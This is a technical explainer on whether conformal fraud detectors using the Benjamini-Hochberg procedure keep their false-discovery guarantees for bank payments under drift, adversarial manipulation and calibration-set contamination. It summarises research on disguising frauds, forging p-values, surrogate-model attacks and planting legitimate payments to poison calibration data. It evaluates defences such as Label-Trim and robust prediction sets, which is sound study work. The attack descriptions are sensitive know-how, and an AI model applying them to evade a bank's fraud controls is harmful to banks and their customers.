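Exchangeability is hard to satisfy with bank payments. In the Italian data that Ventura studied, the average transfer jumped in February. If a bank calibrated its detector on January's payments, many genuine February payments could look unusual. Suppose that in the twelve-fraud example, genuine payments become ten times as likely to score above the whole calibration set. About ten of them would join the twelve frauds at the minimum p-value, and 45% of the flags would be false. Ten such payments would trigger flags even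 if the batch contained no fraud.

Fraud can also disturb exchangeability, because it changes the aggregated features of the customer's later payments. After the €1,400 transfer in the invented account, the genuine €100 payment no longer resembles calibration payments from accounts without fraud. An attacker could also cause such changes deliberately. Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues studied such attacks on both schemes in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (2025).

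The card-payment experiments can't show how much drift matters, because the researchers drew the calibration and test payments at random from the same data. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested the effect of drift on eight public datasets with three detectors each. After a mild change in the data, the FDR clearly exceeded the 10% target in only five of 360 configurations. After a stronger change, it clearly exceeded the target for 15 of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector, and the median FDR reached about 25%.

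If the bank knows how behaviour has changed, it can correct for this by giving more weight to calibration payments of the kinds that have become more common. In the test with the mild change, this correction lowered median power from 9.9% without weights to 8.1% with exact weights and 5.2% with estimated ones. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of payment that is missing from the calibration set, such as transfers through a service that the bank has just introduced.

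A bank could instead keep replacing its calibration set with recent payments, but these are the most likely to include fraud that customers haven't reported yet.

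## Do the guarantees hold when an attacker manipulates transactions?

Whether the guarantees hold depends on which transactions the attacker manipulates. A thief who disguises frauds as normal payments can't push the FDR above its target, but can stop the bank from catching much of the fraud. Someone who makes genuine payments look fraudulent can push the FDR far above its target and overwhelm the bank's analysts with false alarms.

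### Why disguised fraud doesn't break the guarantee

The FDR guarantee requires only that the genuine payments are exchangeable with the calibration payments. The frauds can have any scores at all.

Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) state in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* that, when p-values are independent, the FDR equals the target multiplied by the share of genuine payments in the batch, whatever the frauds look like. With 900 genuine payments in a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%, the FDR is 9%. If the frauds are perfectly hidden, BH flags nothing in 90% of batches. In the other 10%, about nine in ten of its flags are wrong, so the average across all batches is 9%. A bank could therefore meet its target while catching practically no fraud.

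The FDR can't exceed this level even though conformal p-values aren't independent. This limit also holds for AdaDetect, even though it learns from a batch that includes the disguised frauds, because Marandon and colleagues assume only that the data are exchangeable.

The guarantee is safe from disguised fraud only if the frauds don't distort the aggregated features of the account owner's later, genuine payments.

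### Four disguised frauds can hide eight others

Disguising some frauds can also cause BH to miss others that weren't disguised. In the earlier example, with 1,000 calibration payments, 1,000 new ones and a target of 10%, BH flagged twelve frauds that all scored above every calibration payment. Suppose a thief now makes four of them look like ordinary payments. The table shows the result, which is calculated from the BH rule rather than measured in an experiment.

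| | No disguise | Four frauds disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds at the minimum p-value | 12 | 8 |
| Minimum p-value | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| BH limit for that many payments | 0.0012 | 0.0008 |
| Chance that BH flags these frauds | 100% | about 25% |
| Average number of frauds caught | 12 | about 2 |
| FDR | about 7% | about 7% |

The eight remaining frauds are as suspicious as before, but their p-value is now above the BH limit. BH needs ten payments at this minimum p-value to flag any, so it flags nothing unless at least two genuine payments also have it. This happens in about a quarter of batches, and BH then flags every payment at the minimum, so at least a fifth of its flags are wrong. Power falls from 100% to about 16%, while the FDR barely changes.

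*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) derives a ceiling on power for very large batches. With 1,000 calibration payments and a 10% target, its formula limits even a perfect detector to a power of about 50% if frauds make up 0.8% of the batch. If they make up 1.2%, there is no ceiling.

Simulations by Hennhöfer and Preisach suggest that real detectors, which don't separate fraud perfectly, have the same problem. They simulated a detector with an AUC of 0.99, using the same batch size, calibration size and target as above. Power was 43.1% with 20 anomalies in the batch, 10.1% with ten and 1.3% with five. So if a thief perfectly disguised ten of twenty frauds, the bank's chance of catching each of the other ten would fall from about 43% to 10%. Detection also became close to all-or-nothing. With ten anomalies, the chance of finding at least one was 12.8%, the same as the chance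 of finding at least half.

A larger calibration set helps detect the frauds that the thief hasn't disguised. In the twelve-fraud example, about 1,250 calibration payments would lower the minimum p-value enough for BH to flag the other eight. In the simulation with five anomalies, going from 1,000 to 2,500 calibration cases increased power from 1.3% to 18.0%, and exact p-values would have given 44.5%. But no calibration set can help detect a disguised fraud that has the same score as an ordinary payment.

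### How much disguise does it take?

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect of gradual disguise on a different kind of guarantee. The detector, WARDEN, comes with a guarantee that it will flag at most 10% of normal cases on average. The tests covered twelve settings from a collection of image, text and document data, but no bank data. Outliers made up 5% or 10% of the cases.

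The attacker knows the features, the detector's code and the normal cases held back for calibration, but can change only the outliers. The attack moves each outlier in a straight line towards the most similar normal case:

*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*r*

where *x* is the outlier, *r* is the normal case and ε is how much of the distance the attacker covers.

| Share of the distance covered | Outliers detected | Normal cases flagged |
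|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.5% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 21.6% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

When the attacker covered a quarter of the distance, the detector missed nearly two thirds of the outliers it would otherwise have found. The average share of normal cases flagged fell slightly and stayed well below the 10% limit. Single runs varied, and the highest share, 11.2%, occurred before the attacker had disguised anything.

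A limit on the share of normal cases flagged is weaker than a limit on the FDR. If outliers make up 5% of the cases, the averages in the table imply that about 64% of the flags were wrong before the attack and more than 99% at the end. With the same disguise, BH, which limits the FDR, would have flagged almost nothing, leaving analysts with very little to review instead of a steady supply of false alarms.

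The attack changed every feature freely, but a thief who has taken over a bank account controls little more than the amount and time of a payment. If the payment goes to a new recipient from a new device, the thief might not be able to move it even a quarter of the way towards the customer's normal payments. The experiment supports the general claim that detection can collapse while a guarantee holds, but a bank can't use it to estimate how closely a thief could imitate a customer's payments.

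### A few small p-values widen the flagged region

Chen and colleagues study the opposite manipulation, in which the attacker makes genuine payments look suspicious. In their model, the attacker knows which payments are genuine and can change a fixed number of p-values, *c*, after the bank has computed them but before it applies BH. Their INCREASE-*c* attack makes the *c* largest p-values among the genuine payments very small.

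BH will then flag the *c* payments, and it may flag others because each small p-value raises the rank of the rest by one, and the BH limit rises with rank. In an invented batch of 1,000 payments with a 10% target, the limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value is 0.0001 × *k*. Suppose BH flags eight frauds, and the next four p-values are those in the table. The attacker then changes one genuine payment's p-value to almost zero.

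| p-value | Limit before | Flagged before | Limit after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00095 | 0.0009 | No | 0.0010 | Yes |
| 0.00108 | 0.0010 | No | 0.0011 | Yes |
| 0.00115 | 0.0011 | No | 0.0012 | Yes |
| 0.00300 | 0.0012 | No | 0.0013 | No |

One change has added four flags. If the three payments that had narrowly missed the limit are genuine, the share of flags that are false rises from zero to four out of twelve. If they are frauds, the change has led the bank to catch them.

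Chen and colleagues prove that, on average, the attack raises the FDR by

E[*c* / number of payments flagged after the attack]

as long as at least *c* genuine payments have p-values above the target, which is almost always true in a large batch. The damage therefore depends on how many payments BH flags. Ten forged p-values among 500 flags add two percentage points, but among 20 flags they add 50.

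This is why a bank is most exposed when frauds look much like genuine payments. BH then flags few payments or none, and the forged ones make up most of what it flags. The simulations used batches of 900 genuine payments and 100 frauds, with a target FDR of 10%. The table gives the FDR after the attack for each number of standard deviations by which the average fraud score exceeded the average genuine score.

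| p-values changed | No distance | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 81% | 26% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

In the first column, BH flags nothing in about nine batches out of ten without an attack, and in those batches a single forged p-value produces a false flag. In the last column, BH already flags many frauds, so the attacker has to change far more p-values to have the same effect. Ten changes add more flags there, 17 compared with about 11 in the first column, but false alarms make up a smaller share of the total.

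A bank that lowers its FDR target from 10% to 1% to reduce false alarms may become easier to attack. When frauds were hard to distinguish from genuine payments, changing a single p-value raised the FDR more at low targets than at high ones, because a strict BH rule flags fewer payments before the attack.

The attacker's changes don't have to be large. At a distance of two standard deviations, the best possible change to one p-value raised the FDR to 14.0%, almost the same as INCREASE-1, but moved the underlying score only about a tenth as far on average.

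### Twenty changes among a thousand card payments

Chen and colleagues then tested the attack on the 2013 European card payments, using the one-class scheme of Bates and colleagues with an isolation forest. They calibrated the scheme on 141,657 genuine payments and set a target of 10%. The figures are averages over 100 test batches, each containing 900 genuine payments and 100 frauds.

| p-values changed | False share before | False share after | Flags before | Flags after |
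|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 8% | 17% | 48.7 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 9% | 23% | 56.4 | 72.9 |
| 20 | 9% | 31% | 58.1 | 89.1 |

Changing 2% of the p-values more than tripled the false share. Multiplying the averages in the last row shows roughly that BH flagged 53 frauds and five genuine payments before the attack, and about 61 frauds and 28 genuine payments afterwards. It caught more frauds after the attack because the flagged region was wider.

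Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found nearly the same false shares for five, ten and 20 changes (17%, 24% and 31%). For a single change they found 13%, compared with 10% in the original.

One fraud in every ten payments is far above any realistic rate. With fewer frauds, BH would flag fewer payments, and each forged p-value would do more damage. But to use INCREASE-*c* as described, an attacker would have to get inside the bank's systems, because p-values exist only there. Chen and colleagues treat a changed p-value as the result of changed data, but the data would have to change a great deal to produce the p-values this attack needs. In the repeated experiment, the payments that the attack selected had average p-values of 0.98 to 0.99, so it was making some of the most ordinary payments in the batch look like the most suspicious.

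An attacker has less need to know which payments are genuine. They can pick at random from the payments with large p-values, and if at least 90% of the batch is genuine, nearly all of those picked will be genuine.

A small calibration set offers some accidental protection, because one forged payment can't reach the BH limit alone. It can also let an attacker who causes false alarms undo the work of one who hides fraud. In the example with four disguised frauds, two forged genuine payments would bring the number at the minimum p-value to ten, and BH would then flag the eight undisguised frauds as well.

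### A limit on the damage

Zhang and colleagues alter the transactions before the bank computes its scores and p-values. They begin with a full-information attack on AdaDetect, in which the attacker knows all the data, the true labels and the algorithm. The attacker selects a fixed number of genuine payments from the new batch and trains a classifier on the true labels. For each selected payment, the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes this classifier label it as fraud. The bank then runs AdaDetect on the altered batch.

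The researchers prove that the FDR after this attack is at most

α × (*m*₀ − *m*ₐ) / *m* + *m*ₐ × E[1 / max(*R*, 1)]

where

- α is the bank's target for the FDR
- *m* is the number of payments in the batch
- *m*₀ is the number of those that are genuine, including the altered ones
- *m*ₐ is the number of genuine payments that the attacker alters
- *R* is the number of payments that the bank flags after the attack
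- E is the average over many repetitions

The proof treats altered and unaltered genuine payments separately. In the worst case, the bank flags all *m*ₐ altered payments, so their share of the *R* flagged payments is at most *m*ₐ / max(*R*, 1), which gives the second term.

The first term requires the unaltered genuine payments to remain exchangeable with the calibration payments. The attacker's classifier was trained on both groups under the same label, "genuine", so shuffling payments between them would change neither the classifier nor the altered payments. AdaDetect also treats the two groups alike when it learns its scores. Given the frauds and the altered payments, each unaltered genuine payment is therefore still equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

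Now take one of these unaltered payments and suppose that, if BH flags it, BH flags *r* payments in total. BH flags it only if its p-value is at most α*r*/*m*, and the chance of that is at most α*r*/*m*. If it happens, the payment makes up 1/*r* of the flags. Its average contribution to the false share is therefore at most

(α*r* / *m*) × (1 / *r*) = α / *m*

Adding this up over the *m*₀ − *m*ₐ unaltered genuine payments gives the first term.

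Suppose a batch contains 1,000 payments, of which 900 are genuine, and the target is 10%. The attacker alters 50 genuine payments, and the bank flags 150 payments in total. The limit is then

0.1 × (900 − 50) / 1,000 + 50 / 150 = 0.085 + 0.333 ≈ 0.42

Up to 42% of the flags could be false, compared with a target of 10%, and nearly all of the excess comes from the altered payments. The researchers measured a false discovery rate of 36% in one simulation with the same batch size and 50 altered payments.

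The formula gives only an upper limit on the damage, and the bank can't calculate that limit in advance because *R* depends on the attack. The limit also stays within the target only if the attacker alters very few payments. In the same simulation, the formula guaranteed an FDR of at most 10% for no more than one altered payment when the batch contained 100 frauds, and for up to nine when it contained 300. At realistic fraud rates, even one altered payment pushes the limit above the target. In the twelve-fraud example, if the attacker alters one genuine payment and the bank flags 14 payments, the limit is 17%.

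The limit is almost the same for an attacker who knows the data and the algorithm but not the true labels. Its first term uses *m*₀ instead of *m*₀ − *m*ₐ, which raises the result in the worked example from 0.418 to 0.423.

### An attack that needs only the verdicts

The researchers' practical attack requires less knowledge. The attacker has the new batch but doesn't know the training data, the true labels or the type of model. It works as follows:

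1. The bank runs its scheme on the whole batch and tells the attacker which payments it flags.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on these verdicts.
3. The attacker chooses unflagged payments close to the threshold and alters each one until the surrogate detector calls it fraud.
4. The bank runs its scheme again on the batch with the altered payments.

The researchers searched for small changes with two established methods that don't need a gradient. Boundary Attack starts from an example on the fraudulent side of the decision boundary and takes random steps towards the original payment without crossing back. HopSkipJump uses the surrogate detector's decisions to estimate the direction of the nearest boundary, and usually needs fewer decisions than Boundary Attack.

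On the 2013 card payments, the bank had 4,000 genuine payments for training and 1,000 for calibration. The batch contained 900 genuine payments and 100 frauds, and the attacker altered 200 payments. These are the results for AdaDetect with a 10% target, averaged over 20 runs:

| Attack | FDR, random forest | Power, random forest | FDR, neural network | Power, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
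| None | 8% | 78% | 9% | 80% |
| Full-information, HopSkipJump | 60% | 86% | 67% | 95% |
| Practical, HopSkipJump | 56% | 87% | 67% | 86% |
| Full-information, Boundary Attack | 61% | 98% | 66% | 93% |
| Practical, Boundary Attack | 64% | 95% | 65% | 95% |

The practical attack did about as much damage as the full-information one. It also worked when the attacker's surrogate detector was a different type of model from the bank's. When the surrogate was a neural network and the bank used a random forest, the FDR rose from 9% to 60%.

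The measured false discovery rate (FDR) stayed below the researchers' estimated limits of 77% to 85%, but their proof doesn't cover the practical attack. The surrogate detector is trained on the bank's verdicts and not on the calibration payments, so shuffling those payments with genuine ones from the batch could change the result.

Power rose in every case. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker picks unflagged payments near the threshold, including some frauds, and the attack pushes these frauds over it. This can't explain the increase under the full-information attack, which alters only genuine payments. The wider flagged region probably contributes there, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The random forest's figures imply about 85 flags before the attack, including 78 frauds, and about 264 after the practical Boundary Attack, including 95 frauds. Tripling the number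 of flags also triples the largest p-value that BH will flag.

A bank with enough analysts to review all 264 flagged payments would catch more fraud than before the attack, but it would also have to review about 169 false alarms. If its analysts could review only 85 of the flagged payments and picked them at random, they would find about 31 frauds, compared with 78 before the attack. False alarms can therefore cause missed fraud when review capacity is fixed, although a sudden tripling of flags would also be a sign that something was wrong.

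The number of altered payments made a large difference. When the attacker altered ten payments instead of 200, the practical Boundary Attack raised the FDR only from 8% to 10%. If the bank had flagged all ten, and all were genuine, the FDR would have been about 18%, so the bank probably didn't flag most of them. This is possibly because AdaDetect learns from the batch, so its classifier can learn to recognise a large group of similarly altered payments, but ten may be too few. In a simulation with anomalies that were harder to separate from normal cases, the full-information attack raised the FDR only from 8% to 10% with 30 altered cases, but to 40% with 50.

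The researchers also attacked the one-class scheme of Bates and colleagues. These batches contained 1,800 genuine payments and 200 frauds, and the attacker again altered 200 payments.

| Version of the scheme | FDR, no attack | FDR, HopSkipJump | FDR, Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 45% | 48% |
| Stronger guarantee for a fixed calibration set | 9% | 45% | 41% |

The stronger guarantee made little difference. It protects the bank against an unlucky calibration set, but here the calibration set was sound and the attacker had changed the new payments. Zhang and colleagues don't report this scheme's power, the share of fraud it detects, so we can't tell whether it still caught as much fraud.

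The attack also often failed when the surrogate detector simply copied the bank's verdicts, because payments that the surrogate considered fraudulent weren't extreme enough for the bank to flag. So the researchers made the surrogate stricter about what it counted as fraud, but they note that the best setting may differ between datasets. A real attacker would have to find that setting without seeing the results.

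### Would a bank reveal its verdicts?

Research on adversarial attacks commonly assumes that the attacker can see a model's verdicts, but here the attacker needs a verdict on every payment in the batch, as well as each payment's complete features. A customer may find out that the bank has stopped their own payment, but nobody outside the bank normally learns which of a thousand customers' payments it has marked for review.

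The attack also uses p-values, which an attacker who sees only yes-or-no verdicts doesn't have. The researchers chose the unflagged payments with the smallest p-values, and for the one-class scheme they used p-values to make the surrogate detector stricter. The surrogate detector's own scores might be an adequate substitute, but the researchers didn't test this.

The attack also requires the bank to reveal its verdicts, let the attacker change some of the payments and then screen the same batch again. If the bank applies BH to completed payments, nobody can alter them any more. More realistically, an attacker could learn from one day's verdicts and alter payments the next day, but would then be using the surrogate detector on a new batch, possibly with a different BH threshold.

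Someone who could meet all these conditions would probably be an insider or control the systems that pass payments to the detector. They might have easier ways to disrupt the bank, such as deleting flags or changing the threshold.

### Who can alter other customers' payments?

A thief who takes over an account can make new payments from it, but flagging these frauds doesn't raise the FDR. To raise it, the attacker has to change how genuine payments look, and most of those come from accounts the attacker doesn't control. In the AdaDetect experiment, the 200 altered payments made up a fifth of the batch.

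In practice, an attacker would need a smaller share than that, because the damage depends on the number of flags, not the size of the batch. Suppose the invented bank catches 500 of its 1,000 monthly frauds with about 55 false alarms. If an attacker got the bank to flag another 500 genuine payments, or 0.05% of the month's payments, about 53% of the flags would be false. The analysts would still have time to check every flag, and the main harm would be to the 500 customers whose payments came under suspicion.

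An attacker can influence a genuine payment indirectly. A fraudulent payment can make the account owner's next payment look unusual, as the €1,400 transfer did in the earlier example. A dishonest shop might be able to influence the time or category of the card payments it submits. In both cases, the attacker controls only a few features and can't freely choose the direction of the change.

An attacker could also make unusual but legitimate payments between their own accounts. These payments have no victim, so they would count as false discoveries if the bank flagged them. They would also raise the BH limit for the rest of the batch, so the bank might flag other customers' payments that had narrowly avoided being flagged. This would be closer to the flood of false alarms that Lunghi and colleagues describe than to the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested. The bank could respond by closing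 the attacker's accounts.

The experiments don't show whether any of these routes would work. The attack methods minimise the total change to a payment, but the researchers report no checks on whether the altered record is valid or whether the attack changes only what an attacker controls. Because most features in the card data are anonymised, nobody can tell what an altered payment would look like to a customer or whether such a payment could exist.

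### Is an altered payment still genuine?

Zhang and colleagues count every genuine payment as genuine even after an attacker alters it, which produces most of the increase in the FDR. Suppose a customer sends €80 to a supplier and an attacker changes the amount to €1,400 or replaces the recipient. Most people would call the altered payment fraud because the customer never asked for it, and the bank would be right to flag it.

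If all the altered payments counted as fraud, the second term of the limit would disappear. In the worked example, at most 8.5% of the flags would then be false, and the bank would still meet its 10% target. Whether the proof guarantees that target therefore depends on what the attacker has changed.

An altered payment remains genuine only if the customer's instruction stays the same and the change affects the bank's data about the payment. That could happen if someone corrupted the recorded internet address, or if earlier fraud distorted the account's aggregated features. A realistic test would restrict the attacker to such changes, but the attack on the card data could change anything.

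### Leaked accounts are a different problem

Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a bank that uses its protected transaction histories to detect fraud after criminals have obtained customers' account information. These criminals want fraudulent payments to pass unflagged, but the experiments measure how many genuine payments the bank flags by mistake. The attack also made the bank catch more fraud. With the random forest, power (the share of fraud caught) rose from 78% to as much as 98%, so the attack would have hurt a thief using a leaked account.

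The results are more relevant to someone who wants to discredit a bank's fraud controls or exhaust its analysts than to a thief. A thief needs to know how far power falls when frauds imitate normal payments, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured that on the card data. Carminati and colleagues used a surrogate attack to show that thieves can disguise bank transfers from several kinds of detector, but none of those detectors used conformal p-values or BH. A direct test would apply that attack to a bank that uses BH and report power separately for disguised and undisguised frauds, since disguising some frauds can also hide the others.

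## Do the guarantees hold when the reference data contain undetected fraud?

Undetected fraud in the calibration set usually makes a conformal method flag fewer payments. The bank then raises fewer false alarms than its limit allows, but it also misses more fraud. Unlike the attacks on new payments, this contamination can happen without anyone intending it.

### Why a bank can't be sure its calibration set is clean

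A conformal method needs payments known to be genuine, but a bank has only payments that nobody has identified as fraud. In the card payment system studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the blocks came within a week to ten days, but cardholders reported some frauds weeks later.

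The bank could leave the latest ten days out of its calibration set. That would remove much of the hidden card fraud but few of the scams that victims report years later, and the remaining payments would be slightly out of date.

The invented bank misses 200 of its 1,000 monthly frauds. If no customer reports them, about 0.02% of the payments it believes to be genuine are fraudulent. A random calibration set of 1,000 such payments would usually contain no fraud, but a set of 100,000 would contain about 20.

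### Five hidden frauds among a thousand payments

In the twelve-fraud example, with 1,000 calibration payments, 1,000 new ones and a 10% target, BH flagged every fraud. Now add five undetected frauds with extreme scores to the calibration set. A new fraud that scores above all the genuine payments but below these five has a p-value of

(1 + 5) / (1,005 + 1) ≈ 0.006

Without the hidden frauds, its p-value would be about 0.001. The table shows how the number of hidden frauds with higher scores affects BH.

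| Hidden frauds scoring above the new one | Its smallest possible p-value | Payments BH needs at or below that p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 60 |

If all five hidden frauds score above the twelve new ones, BH misses all twelve. If the old and new frauds are of the same type, so that every ordering of their scores is equally likely, BH has about a 1 in 300 chance of flagging anything. Even a single hidden fraud of that type would reduce the chance to 23%.

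A larger calibration set doesn't help if it contains the same share of fraud. With 10,000 genuine payments and 50 hidden frauds, a new fraud that scores below all 50 still has a p-value of at least 0.005.

The damage depends on the hidden frauds' scores. Many frauds stay hidden because they look ordinary, and an ordinary score in the calibration set hardly affects the smallest p-values. Hidden frauds do more damage if the current detector gives them high scores. Such frauds can stay hidden if, for example, an older detector missed them or an analyst wrongly cleared them.

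### When contamination keeps false alarms low

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that false alarms stay controlled under fairly mild conditions. Suppose the calibration set contains *n*₀ genuine payments and *n*₁ hidden frauds, and the bank flags every payment with a p-value of *t* or less. The chance that it flags a new genuine payment is at most

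*t* − *n*₁ / (*n*₀ + 1) × (1 − *t* − *F*)

where *F* is the average share of hidden frauds that score at or below the cutoff for a flag.

Take 970 genuine payments, 30 hidden frauds and a threshold of 5%. About 50 of the 1,000 scores lie above the cutoff. If 15 of them belong to hidden frauds, only about 35 belong to genuine payments, so a new genuine payment has about a 3.6% chance of a flag. The formula gives the same result:

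0.05 − 30 / 971 × (0.95 − 0.50) ≈ 0.036

The chance of a false alarm stays below *t* as long as the share of hidden frauds that score above the cutoff is greater than *t*, which is 5% in this example. Bashari and colleagues expect this to hold if the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody has chosen the frauds to defeat it. Like the ordinary guarantee, this one may fail if customers change their habits.

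Contamination in the calibration set can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, simulated a calibration set with 5% contamination. The false-alarm rate fell to about 0.9%, although the threshold allowed 5%. They warn that the rate can exceed the allowed level if the contamination is adversarial, has low scores or also affects the detector's training.

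Low-scoring hidden frauds alone weaken the guarantee only slightly. If all 30 hidden frauds in the example scored below the cutoff, the formula's limit would rise from 5% to 5.15%.

The theorem covers one payment at a fixed threshold, not BH. *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) concludes that the FDR limit still holds under BH if the uncontaminated part of the calibration set is large enough. The bank doesn't need to know which records are clean. If the contaminated part is relatively large, however, BH may lose power or flag nothing.

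### Checking suspicious records before removing them

To recover the lost power, Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim:

1. The bank scores the calibration payments and picks a fixed number with the highest scores.
2. Analysts find out which of these are fraudulent.
3. The bank removes the confirmed frauds and keeps all the other payments, including the genuine ones with high scores.
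4. It computes p-values from the remaining set.

Deleting all the highest-scoring payments without checking them would save work but break the guarantee. If the bank deletes the top ten payments from the contaminated set in the example, it removes the five frauds but also the five most unusual genuine payments. A new genuine payment then gets the smallest p-value, about 0.001, if it would have ranked among the top six of 1,001 genuine payments. The chance of that is 0.6%, six times what the p-value implies. In the twelve-fraud batch, about six genuine payments would get the smallest p-value instead of one, and nearly a third of the flags would be false.

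With Label-Trim, the bank would check the same ten payments and put the five genuine ones back. The smallest p-value would again be about 0.001, and BH would flag all twelve frauds.

The researchers prove that Label-Trim approximately controls false alarms if the number of checks is at most *t*(*n* + 1), where *t* is the threshold and *n* is the size of the calibration set. With 2,500 records and a threshold of 2%, that allows 50 checks. BH thresholds are much lower. If the invented bank had a perfect detector and a 10% target, BH's threshold would be about 0.011%, so the theorem would cover only 11 checks in a calibration set of 100,000, even though that set might contain 20 hidden frauds.

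The proof also assumes that the analysts' answers are correct. If analysts mistake unusual genuine payments for fraud, the bank removes those payments from the reference data and raises its false-alarm rate, just as it would if it deleted them without checking.

### How much power the checks recover

Bashari and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets and three tabular ones, which contain the 2013 European card payments, space shuttle measurements and network connections. In each test, they mixed the same share of outliers into the training and calibration data and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

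The card payment experiment used an isolation forest trained on 2,000 records and calibrated on 2,500. The test data contained 950 genuine payments and 50 frauds. At a threshold of 2%, the contaminated calibration set produced fewer false alarms than allowed. Label-Trim with 50 checks detected more fraud while keeping false alarms at about 2% or below. Deleting the highest-scoring records without checking them pushed false alarms above the limit.

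The results were similar on the shuttle data. With 3% contamination, 40 to 50 checks recovered nearly all the power of a clean calibration set.

The table shows averages over the six image datasets, with a threshold of 1% and 50 checks. Relative power is each method's power compared with that of using the contaminated set as it is.

| Calibration set | False alarms, 1% contamination | Relative power, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Relative power, 5% contamination |
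|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Highest scores deleted unchecked | 1.7% | 1.66 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Clean | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Unchecked deletion has the highest power because it flags far more images, including up to 3.6 times as many normal ones as the threshold allows. Label-Trim raises power but still misses many outliers. When the outliers were photographs of house numbers and contamination was 5%, it raised power from 13.7% to about 26%, compared with about 30% for a clean set.

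The researchers also tried using the 50 checks to build a small clean calibration set from randomly chosen records. This flagged nothing at the 1% threshold, because 50 records can't produce a p-value below about 2%.

Contamination of 1% to 5% is far above the 0.02% estimated for the invented bank. But the damage depends on how the contamination rate compares with the threshold, and 0.02% is above a BH threshold of 0.011%. Even this little hidden fraud could therefore matter if the frauds have high scores.

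### When an attacker chooses the records

Bashari and colleagues exclude adversarial contamination from their analysis and use randomly chosen outliers in their experiments. Claims about what an attacker could achieve are therefore inferences from the p-value formula.

A thief benefits from the loss of power, so the most useful records to plant are those with extreme scores that the bank will accept as genuine. The thief could create these without committing fraud, by making strange but legitimate payments between their own accounts and waiting for the bank to include them in its calibration set.

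Suppose the invented bank picks 100,000 of a month's million payments at random for calibration, and 200 of the million are such planted payments. About 20 of the planted payments will enter the calibration set. If they score above next month's frauds, the smallest p-value those frauds can reach is about 21/100,001, or 0.00021. To flag anything, BH would need about 2,100 payments at or below that value, but there are only 1,000 frauds. BH would therefore flag nothing, even if the detector ranked every fraud above every ordinary payment.

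Label-Trim wouldn't solve this, because an analyst who checked the planted payments would correctly call them genuine. A bank could limit how many calibration payments come from one customer, which would force the attacker to use more accounts. It could also exclude transfers between accounts with the same owner, as long as it applied the same exclusion to the new payments.

According to *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023), fraudsters who experiment with ways past a detector can leave behind abandoned accounts. These accounts look suspicious but have done nothing to justify action, so their labels may be wrong. The paper adds that fraudsters may create some of them deliberately to poison datasets, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

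Planting records is a poor way to cause false alarms. Low-scoring records enlarge the calibration set without adding high scores, which makes p-values slightly smaller. An attacker would have to supply about half of the set to double a genuine payment's chance of a false alarm. By contrast, Chen and colleagues could greatly raise the FDR by changing a single p-value in the new batch.

The frauds in the Milan poisoning attack look ordinary, so they would probably do less harm in the calibration set than in the training data.

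Poisoned training data can break the guarantee itself if the attacker knows which payments are in the calibration set. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, point out that the attacker could manipulate training so that the model treats those payments differently from new ones. If the model learned to give the calibration payments unusually low scores, new genuine payments would look suspicious by comparison. The attacker would need detailed inside knowledge or a leak of the bank's reference data.

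### Repairs with worst-case guarantees

Most methods for repairing conformal guarantees produce prediction sets instead of p-values. A prediction set contains every label the method can't rule out, which for a payment might be "genuine", "fraud" or both. The usual guarantee, called coverage, is that the set includes the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Removing "genuine" from an honest payment's prediction set could cause a false alarm, and adding it to a fraudulent payment's set could let the fraud through. Protection usually requires larger sets, which leave more payments undecided.

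Scholten and Günnemann protect against both changes. They divide the calibration data into separate parts, compute a prediction set from each and keep the labels that appear in enough of those sets. Changing one record affects only one part, so an attacker has to change several records to alter the result. They also train separate models on different parts of the training data and combine their predictions by vote.

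The experiment used images, with 1,000 calibration records divided into 22 parts and a coverage target of 90%. With up to four poisoned calibration records, the method could guarantee that more than 93% of the prediction sets would not lose a label. With up to 15 poisoned records, it could guarantee that more than 87% would not gain one. The sets remained small, averaging 0.94 labels.

Protection against poisoned training data was weaker and had greater drawbacks. With four poisoned training records, the researchers could guarantee for only 34% of the sets that no label would be lost, and the average set grew to 3.18 labels out of ten. Training each model on less data can also reduce its accuracy.

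*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) calculates how far an attacker could move the scores by altering inputs or calibration records, then enlarges the prediction sets enough to maintain coverage in the worst case. The guarantee allows for changes to the features or labels of existing calibration records but, as Scholten and Günnemann note, not for the insertion of new ones. It therefore wouldn't protect against a thief who plants payments in the calibration data.

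*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) provide similar guarantees for altered inputs. Both describe an attacker who can change an image by a limited total distance. This limit, like those in other methods borrowed from image recognition, poorly describes what a thief can change.

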